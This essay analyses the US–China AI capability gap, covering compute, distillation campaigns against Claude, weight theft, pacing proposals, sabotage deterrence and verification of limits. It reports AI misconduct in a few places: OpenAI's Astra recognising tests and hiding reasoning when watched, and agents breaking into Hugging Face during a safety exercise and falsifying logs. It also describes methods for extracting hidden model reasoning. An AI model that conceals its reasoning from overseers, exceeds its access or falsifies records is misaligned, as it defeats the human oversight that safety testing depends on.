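Analysts measure the gap in months by checking how much earlier an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months since 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, ranging from four to 14.

Any single comparison is less certain than that average. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December 2025 and scored 144.6. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, which puts DeepSeek about seven and a half months behind. But the confidence interval for DeepSeek's score runs from 141.0 to 147.2. If the true score is at the top of that range, the first American model to match it was xAI's Grok 4, less than five months earlier. If it is at the bottom, OpenAI's o3-mini had matched it ten months earlier.

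Measuring the gap in months can also hide a change of pace. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones, or 8 points on the index. The closed models had just improved unusually fast; at the index's recent average of 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes the backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was at the follower's level) from the forward-looking gap (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level). If automation speeds up American research, the backward-looking gap could stay at six months while the forward-looking gap grows.

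Other recent estimates are similar. The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in July 2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A joint assessment by the American and British governments found Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, used METR's task lengths to estimate a gap of 4.4 months in September. The best open model was then three points behind the leader on a separate index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By November, after the firm had changed its tests and American companies had released new models, the best Chinese model trailed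 by 18 points, 47 to 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Two biases probably make the gap look too small. First, developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Second, the usual method dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese labs seem to release theirs quickly. The real gap may therefore be closer to eight or nine months.

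### How 16 times the compute becomes 13 months

According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimated that a 16-fold US advantage in compute should, by itself, produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP based the estimate on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past.

A simple formula gives the same result. If R is the ratio of the two sides' compute, and g is the yearly growth in effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods), the follower's delay is

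ln(R) / ln(g) years.

For R = 16, a delay of 13 months requires effective compute to grow about 13-fold a year, for example through four times as much compute and methods a little over three times as efficient. The formula assumes that the follower knows every method the leader knows and lacks only chips, so it gives a much shorter delay than the three years in the two-rival model. If IFP's calculation works similarly, the 13 months already account for ideas spreading through papers and job changes.

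The result depends heavily on both inputs:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay if the US has 16 times the compute | 10 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5-fold (compute 2.6, methods 2.5) | 18 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| 13-fold (IFP's 13 months) | 13 months | 11 months | 9 months |
| 40-fold (compute 4, methods 10) | 9 months | 7 months | 6 months |

Chips alone explain the measured gap in the bottom right corner, while copying has to account for almost a year in the top left.

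IFP attributes the difference between 13 months and the measured gap to distillation, which it estimates is worth about 6.5 months. By the formula, halving the delay is equivalent to reducing the compute ratio from 16 to 4, so 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. IFP based its estimate partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. Training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But DeepSeek could see all of its own model's reasoning. A large Chinese model trained on output from an American model whose reasoning is hidden might gain much less.

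In a more recent report, IFP instead uses a 10-fold compute advantage and an 8-month lead, which would grow by another 7 months if the US could stop distillation, a figure it attributes to an American industry estimate. Together these numbers imply a 15-month delay from chips alone, as in the top row of the table. But IFP also suggests in the report that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, which would put the delay at 7 months, as in the bottom row. The two claims are hard to reconcile, although the tenfold figure could itself include gains from distillation.

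### Catching up without distillation

Chinese labs could also be closing the gap with more efficient methods of their own. Their smaller compute budgets give them a strong reason to look for such methods. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). DeepSeek has invented a widely admired form of attention that needs less compute. ChinaTalk doubts that such methods explain much of the catching up, citing Anson Ho's argument that labs with little compute have no obvious advantage in finding better software, since they can run fewer experiments. American labs can also adopt whatever Chinese labs publish, so a published method narrows the gap only if it gives more help to labs with fewer chips.

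Following a known path probably helps more. A follower can skip experiments that failed elsewhere and put a larger share of its compute into the final training run. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's. If all of China's labs matched it, a 16-fold American advantage in total compute would shrink to about 7-fold in final runs, and the expected delay would fall from 13 months to 9. If they matched Z.ai's share instead, the delay would fall only to about 12 months. Waiting also saves money, because suppliers sell training data and reinforcement learning environments to the leading labs at a premium, then more widely and far more cheaply some months later.

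Open-weight models spread these gains within China. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that after one Chinese developer acquires a capability, the others can freely train on its model. SemiAnalysis sees the gap between open and closed models moving in cycles, in which a leading lab jumps ahead with a new technique and others work out what it did and copy it. In each cycle so far, open models have taken about half as long to catch up as in the one before.

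Chinese labs also have the people to do this quickly. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and more of them now stay there. Researchers who change jobs bring methods to their new labs, but nobody seems to have measured how many months this saves.

If the real gap is eight or nine months and chips alone would produce a gap of nine to thirteen, distillation accounts for between zero and five months. Slower growth in effective compute would raise that estimate again. This subtraction can't settle how much distillation contributes, and outsiders can't test it directly. According to CNAS, a direct test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do best on science and coding tests and worse on abstract puzzles. That pattern could come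 from copying the skills that are easiest to copy, or from developers concentrating on the skills that customers pay for.

### What distillation takes from a model

In distillation, one model, called the student, learns to copy another, called the teacher. The technique is about twenty years old and mostly uncontroversial. In 2019 the company Hugging Face used it to make a language model 40% smaller while keeping 97% of its performance, according to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs*. As recently as October 2024, OpenAI published instructions for distilling its models.

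Distillation saves the student's developer much of the compute that reinforcement learning requires, because the student can learn from the teacher's successful solutions without repeating its failed attempts. The student learns more if the solutions include the teacher's reasoning. CNAS describes further uses of a strong model, such as inventing practice problems, removing errors from training data and grading a weaker model's attempts. All of this runs on the American company's chips, which leaves the Chinese lab's own chips free for other work.

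A model trained only by distillation can come close to the model it imitates but has trouble surpassing it. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one Chinese outlet reported that he thought the practice would at best keep narrowing the gap, while an American one reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. ByteDance could become a useful test case, but it has more chips than other Chinese developers, so its success without distillation would not show that they could succeed without it too.

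### What the American companies allege

In September 2026, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company accused seven Chinese labs of covertly extracting Claude's capabilities. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives totals for four of them:

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
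| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | More than 3.4 million | June and July |

The other three were Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to get Claude to reveal its reasoning, then trained three generations of its Qwen models on it. It also says that Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's.

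CNAS cites an estimate that 16 million earlier exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.4 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens. By comparison, DeepSeek's R1 learned from only about 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples.

The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations that month. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that they named six companies and listed the American models each had targeted. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". That claim goes further than the public evidence, because exchange counts can show that a lab collected a lot of data but not how much its models improved as a result.

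China's embassy in Washington dismissed the White House's first such claim, in April, as "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. Several leading Chinese labs also dispute that distillation explains their progress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, which they helped found to advance safety research. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai objects to this American response, describing it as joining forces against Chinese competitors.

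Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in these accusations, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind them. Still, the accusations are specific, and the intelligence agencies support them. So many companies also probably wouldn't run operations this large for months if they gained nothing.

### Whether the companies can stop it

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, screen requests for signs of extraction and block methods that labs had used to recover the hidden text. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that simulated attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find workarounds. It also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses. Hindustan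 Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue.

Even a 99% cut would leave a lab as ambitious as Alibaba with 14 billion to 38 billion tokens over three months, at least twice as many as R1 learned from. The remaining data would be less useful without the reasoning, but researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Chinese customers can also buy access to Claude from resellers, some of which sell their users' conversations as training data. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

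The crackdown is also a rough test of IFP's estimate. If distillation narrows the gap by six or seven months and the defences hold, the gap should grow towards 13 months over the next year or so. But the new rule on rented chips took effect at almost the same time and should also widen the gap, so the two effects will be hard to separate.

### Stolen secrets and stolen models

Distillation copies part of what a model can do, while someone who steals a model's weights (its parameters) has the whole model and can read all of its reasoning. IFP writes that well-resourced groups with state backing can already steal weights and that AI companies can't currently prevent it. None of the accusations against the Chinese labs above involves stolen weights, but neither a thief nor a victim would have much reason to disclose a theft.

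The public evidence is firmer for the theft of research secrets. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). One indictment is weak evidence of how common this is. Secrets also lose their value within months if rivals would soon have worked out the same methods anyway.

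Better protection looks cheap compared with what it protects. IFP cites a RAND estimate that a data centre able to protect a model from the most capable attackers would cost $277 million to $345 million, less than 1% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. But a company that sells access to a model has to run it in many data centres, so one secure site would mainly protect models the company keeps to itself.

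### What changes when AI does the research

Automating research gives companies a reason to keep their best models internal, since a model that speeds up their own research may be worth more to them than the revenue from selling it. Rivals would then have less to copy. The distillation campaigns Anthropic described all targeted models on general release, not its restricted Mythos models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would start learning from it six months later.

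The skills that automated research needs most are among the hardest to hide once a model is on the market. When Claude works as a coding agent, the customer sees which files it edits and which tests it runs, even if its reasoning stays hidden. A Chinese lab can train on those actions, check the resulting code automatically and continue with its own reinforcement learning. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February came from a MiniMax campaign focused on agentic coding, and Alibaba's campaign targeted software engineering and long tasks. Judgement about which experiment to try next is harder to check and probably harder to copy, so Chinese labs may get AI that is good at running experiments before they get AI that is good at choosing them.

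A lab can also benefit from a rival's model without copying it. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to build its internal training infrastructure and to work on model architecture and reinforcement-learning environments. In effect, Alibaba was using American automated researchers running on someone else's chips. For a lab short of compute, losing that access could hurt as much as losing the training data.

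A Chinese lab that stole a leading American research model would still be limited by how much compute it had. Suppose the lab had 180,000 H100e and used half of them to run the model and half for the agents' experiments. At the rates implied by OpenAI's bills, it could run roughly 10,000 to 41,000 eight-hour agent shifts a day, more labour than any AI company's human research staff provides. If OpenAI had 4.5 million H100e and divided them the same way, it could run 25 times as many shifts with the same model and have 25 times as much compute for experiments.

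The thief would therefore start level and then fall behind again. In the two-rival model, a thief with a sixteenth of its victim's compute would need a year to get as far as the victim got in three months, and it would have to steal again to keep up. A single theft would help most if the thief could quickly get more chips, or if the stolen model was already good enough for the thief's purposes.

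## What a lead would be used for: racing, pacing, deterrence or agreement

Americans who want to keep the lead in compute disagree about what it is for. President Trump wants to reach more powerful AI before China does. Dario Amodei wants to use part of the lead to slow down AI development. Some writers expect a rival that is falling behind to threaten sabotage, and others want the two governments to agree on limits. The choice depends on how many months ahead the lead in compute puts the US, and on whether outsiders can tell what the chips in a data centre are doing.

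### Racing

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, Trump told reporters that the United States would not slow down. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he put the American lead at a year or a year and a half and saw no reason to share technology while the country was so far ahead. In November he said "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

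Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent adds a defensive reason, saying that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best protection is for American labs to stay at the frontier. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, similarly wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to Reuters' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. If both governments think this way, each new model from one country gives the other a reason to hurry.

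Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, also wants the United States to stay ahead and to use its advantage for national security. He worries that AI will help authoritarian governments with surveillance and censorship. But in GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* he adds the condition, which Trump does not, that AI must not concentrate too much power in the hands of companies and the state.

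How much a country loses by not racing depends on whether its lead compounds. In the two-rival model, a head start of a few months is enormously valuable if there is an intelligence explosion, so a country that slowed down just before one could lose a great deal. Without an explosion, a leader that slowed its research for a while but kept adding chips would gradually regain its old lead.

Racing also makes it harder to stop when something looks wrong. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes the case of OpenAI's Astra. The company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. Safety testers then found that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was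 safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

Rodriguez blames competition for AI companies' reluctance to slow down. A company that holds back for a week risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so none wants to go first, even if all of them think a slowdown would be safer. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection. This pressure comes mostly from other American companies, and a lead over China does not reduce it.

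### Pacing, and how much time a lead can buy

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the option of slowing down later and did not call for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

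Amodei went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing three steps that The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out. Companies would first give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support.

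Qian quotes Amodei as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead.

A country that slows down to work on safety can gain at most the length of its lead in extra time before its rival catches up. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and cut their pace in half, while China continues as before. China catches up after 16 months, by which time the Americans have made eight months' worth of progress and gained eight months for safety work. A gentler slowdown could continue for longer before China caught up, but it would gain no more time for safety work.

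Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. In November, he estimated that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). On that estimate, the democracies could gain a year at most by slowing down alone. To gain two, they would need a longer lead or for China to slow down too.

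Amodei's plan for slowing down includes tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against theft and distillation. In his second essay, published on 30 November, he backed three bills meant to restrain China. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get to powerful AI first. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is more secure than this concern implies, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country.

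#### Whether China would slow down too

ChinaTalk argues that American labs don't have a fixed lead they can use up by slowing down, because Chinese labs depend on American progress. It compares the Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. If the front rider slows down, the one behind can overtake but then has to face the wind.

How an American slowdown would affect the US lead depends on the method. If American companies only hold finished models back for longer, Chinese labs also have to wait longer to learn from them, so the gap should stay about the same or even grow. But this does not slow research inside the American companies. Restricting their compute, or their use of AI in research, would slow it, but would also shrink the lead.

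Giving up compute may shorten a lead by less than people expect. Under the formula that converts a 16-fold compute advantage into a 13-month lead, giving up half of the compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months, and giving up three quarters would shorten it by six and a half. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with China.

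The argument is more convincing for a slowdown of a year or two than for a long one. Rhodium Group projects that fast growth in Chinese chip production would shrink the American compute advantage considerably by 2030. With more chips, Chinese labs would have less need to follow American labs in order to make progress.

#### Whether any lead would feel large enough

Qian's objection to Amodei is psychological. People in Washington told her that the United States needed a bigger lead before it could comfortably slow down, but when she asked how big, nobody had a clear answer. She infers from their policies that they will always want a larger lead.

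She thinks this happens because, whenever the measured gap looks reassuring, people add other Chinese strengths to the comparison, such as engineers, electricity, data, or success in selling and applying AI. Qian argues that most of these would not help China overtake during a slowdown. For instance, of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Labs in both countries also pre-train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet, since Chinese makes up about 1.1% of web content.

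If she is right, tighter export controls won't result in pacing by themselves, because opponents of any limit can still argue that the US should get ahead first. Supporters of pacing could answer her by committing in advance to the size of lead at which they would slow down, for example once it has stayed above 12 months for half a year. Neither the US government nor Anthropic seems to have named such a threshold.

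### What Anthropic's own delay achieves

Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

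The delay probably has little effect on overall AI progress, because it involves one pre-training run at one company. Anthropic can meanwhile improve its existing models through post-training, and its rivals can carry on as before. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Outsiders can't confirm even the six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share-sale prospectus. Tech Trenches believes there was a real delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic alone decides when the pause ends.

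Anthropic's other measure restricts automated research directly. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the period. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

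Suppose each new model makes research 30% faster than the one before and remains the best for 90 days. During the wait, the older model keeps doing the research at the old speed.

| Wait before the new model does research | Research lost over 90 days |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 4% |
| 60 days | 15% |
| 90 days | 23% |

A wait of the same length slows research more when the loop runs faster. If each new model doubled the speed of research and remained the best for only 30 days, a 14-day wait would reduce the research done in that period by 23%. A compulsory wait also sets a minimum time between AI generations, which Ord thinks would keep growth from becoming infinite. If 60 to 90 days had to pass between the end of one model's training and the start of its work on a successor, there could be at most four to six generations a year.

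A waiting period would therefore do little to slow today's research but would restrain an explosion. A country that observed the rule alone would also lose the most ground during an explosion, when a lead would be worth the most. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would enforce such rules, and that large companies with many lawyers would end up writing them.

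### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that expects to lose the race can try to stop it. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that rivals will sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

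The argument for deterrence is that a rival with superintelligence may gain overwhelming military power if it keeps control of the system, and endangers everyone if it loses control. Other states therefore have good reason to act early. They could begin with spying and with cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run, then attack a data centre's power or cooling, and bomb it as a last resort. A government that expects this response has less reason to race for superintelligence.

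Large data centres are essential to this scheme because they are hard to hide. Epoch AI can follow the growth of Huawei's Horinger site from satellite images, and a site the size of Colossus 2 is even more conspicuous. Rivals who see such a site being built have both a warning and a target. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued against an American crash programme to build superintelligence in a huge desert complex, because China would notice it and might attack. They prefer building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and having states make clear in advance what would provoke one.

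If they are right, a compute advantage is less useful than the racers hope, because the leader can't use its chips to pull far ahead without risking an attack.

The threat of attack is less convincing against automated research than against a single giant training run. Satellite images can show how many buildings a site has, but not whether the chips inside are being used to serve customers or design a new model. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's data and staff, could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. Unless it had very good spies, a foreign government would have worse information than METR when deciding whether to attack. It could easily attack without cause or wait too long.

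Destroying a data centre might not achieve much either. Agents and small experiments can move to other sites, and a developer can keep copies of its models in many places. In the two-rival model, where research speed grows with the square root of compute, destroying a tenth of the leader's chips slows its research by about 5%. Destroying half slows it by 29%, and a leader that began with 16 times as much compute as its rival would still do research nearly three times as fast. Even a less damaging attack could still start a war between nuclear powers.

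In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after an attack that nobody could mistake. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear deterrence because it requires a state to strike first, over something its rival might be about to build. Research also speeds up gradually, so there may be no moment that both sides recognise as crossing the line.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang defend MAIM as a description of how threatened states would behave with or without a treaty. A threat of sabotage can also deter a rival even if the sabotage might fail. Investors might hesitate to put $50 billion into a site that a foreign power had named as a target. But the same uncertainty could persuade a government to hide its research or spread it out, which would make the research harder to monitor.

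### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At their September summit in Washington, the US and China planned a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo thinks one likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country. This has already happened between companies, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. If agents broke into a Chinese data centre, Beijing might mistake it for the kind of sabotage that MAIM describes, so a working hotline would be useful even to governments that agree on nothing else.

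Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that the two countries can agree on much more than this. He thinks the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence but did not define it. The next day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026),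 Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

None of this limits automated research. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that chip restrictions would continue, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump told Fox News he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

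### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an unusually direct warning on its website. The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published under the name 青原 (2026), states that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

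Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls the essay's language the strongest about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) collects more cautious readings. Some readers take the essay as the journal's own view and see no change of policy. Some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. The essay doesn't call for slowing down.

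The idea had already appeared in China. A safety framework issued under the country's internet regulator in 2024 considered AI that copies itself and competes with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, and an expert commentary on the regulator's website mentioned threats to human survival. In November, a more authoritative outlet published the idea. Qiushi's website ran the passage again on 27 November, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the wording is unlikely to have been an oversight.

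An extract in Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) makes proposals that are much milder than its warning. It recommends starting with subjects that are not very sensitive, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. An agreement about automated research would come late in that process. If research speeds up within a year or two, as some readers of METR's assessment expect, the two countries would probably not reach one in time.

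Chinese developers may feel less urgency than the essay expresses. jacquesthibs has the impression that they have come to believe in human-level AI but not in AI far beyond that level. A company with this view has little reason to want limits on AI self-improvement.

### Export controls as an obstacle and as leverage

An article in Qiushi says that distrust between the major powers, caused partly by repeated unilateral export controls, is holding up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. A *GT Voice* editorial in the state-run Global Times accuses people in Washington of using AI risk as a pretext for cutting off chips, and American companies of using it to keep competitors out. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newspaper described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

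These complaints serve China's interests, but they expose a real difficulty in Amodei's plan. His second step calls for the largest possible lead over China, and his third for China's cooperation. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should accept limits that would keep it permanently in second place.

On the other hand, the controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. Washington tightened its rules on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders still agreed on modest guardrails. The controls also mean the United States could offer access to chips in exchange for limits that inspectors can check, and that offer is worth more while China is short of chips. If, as McGuire says, China still believes it can catch up, a wider gap might make Beijing more willing to negotiate. It might equally persuade Beijing that it can rely only on its own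 chips and secret projects.

The AI Futures Project has proposed the most ambitious agreement. Under its July 2026 plan, the United States and China would jointly pause frontier research for a couple of years, with safeguards against cheating, and delay superintelligence until 2040. In the Semafor column *View*, Reed argues that the plan is less hostile to AI than its critics claim, since today's models could support years of economic growth. But he says it reads a bit like a fairy tale, because it depends on world leaders setting aside politics and greed.

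### Checking limits on automated research

Any agreement needs a way to catch cheating, and most proposals rely on chips, because chips are physical objects that only a few companies make. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors could check large training runs. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the network it was training. The developer would keep records of the run, and inspectors would pick chips at random and repeat parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched.

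Inspectors wouldn't have to examine many chips. If a share f of the chips took part in a forbidden run, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of a country's chips took part, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time, whether the country had a million chips or ten million.

Inspection only works for chips the inspectors know about. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China is uncertain by more than 1 million H100 equivalents. China would have to declare these chips, and the United States would probably have to promise not to punish their owners. Otherwise, an agreement would cover only the chips that were already easy to find.

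Automated research is harder to police than large training runs. An automated researcher looks much like a customer's coding assistant, since both are finished models generating text and code. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to find out who had asked for the work and why, and companies would resist showing this to a foreign rival. A cluster at the new American threshold for rented chips could also do useful research, yet it is far too small to fall under a limit on frontier training.

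There is also no agreed way to tell how fast the AI frontier is moving. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure its speed, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause" as a goal.

Amodei's waiting period avoids some of these problems. Checking it requires knowing when a model finished training and whether anyone used it for capabilities research in the following weeks. Evaluators with employee-like access could learn this from internal records, though they would have to judge what counts as safety work, which is exempt. Anthropic and OpenAI now give evaluators this kind of access. No Chinese developer seems to, so evaluators could currently verify a waiting period only in the United States.

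### Who benefits from the story of a race

Wang and Bequelin write in *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos* that almost every serious proposal to restrain American AI companies meets the objection that it would help China. They accept that the world would be more censored and more hostile to human rights if Beijing dominated AI. But they think companies use that danger to escape democratic control. They also dispute that rules put the United States at a disadvantage, arguing that hospitals, schools and police forces will adopt AI more readily if someone is liable when it goes wrong. They add that China would win a contest in secrecy and impunity, because its courts and legislators don't restrain the state.

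The companies also face the opposite accusation. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asks whether the September call for a slowdown was about safety or strategy, given how much money Anthropic and OpenAI could raise by going public. The article casts doubt on whether voluntary restraint would last. Scientists did restrain themselves after the 1975 Asilomar conference on DNA research, but Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max.

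Anthropic can be accused of self-interest in supporting both chip controls, which weaken its Chinese competitors, and safety rules, which may weigh more on smaller American ones. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha nevertheless takes Amodei's warnings as sincere and sees him as someone close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what he expects.

Amodei has a stake in the debate, but he can still be right, and people can test his claims without settling his motives. People with no stake in Anthropic can estimate American and Chinese compute, the gap between the two countries' models and the effect of distillation. His claims about what happens inside the company are harder to test. They deserve more trust when they involve a sacrifice by Anthropic and outsiders can check them. The embedded evaluators come closest to meeting both conditions, although Anthropic can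 still redact their findings. The six-week delay meets at most the first condition.
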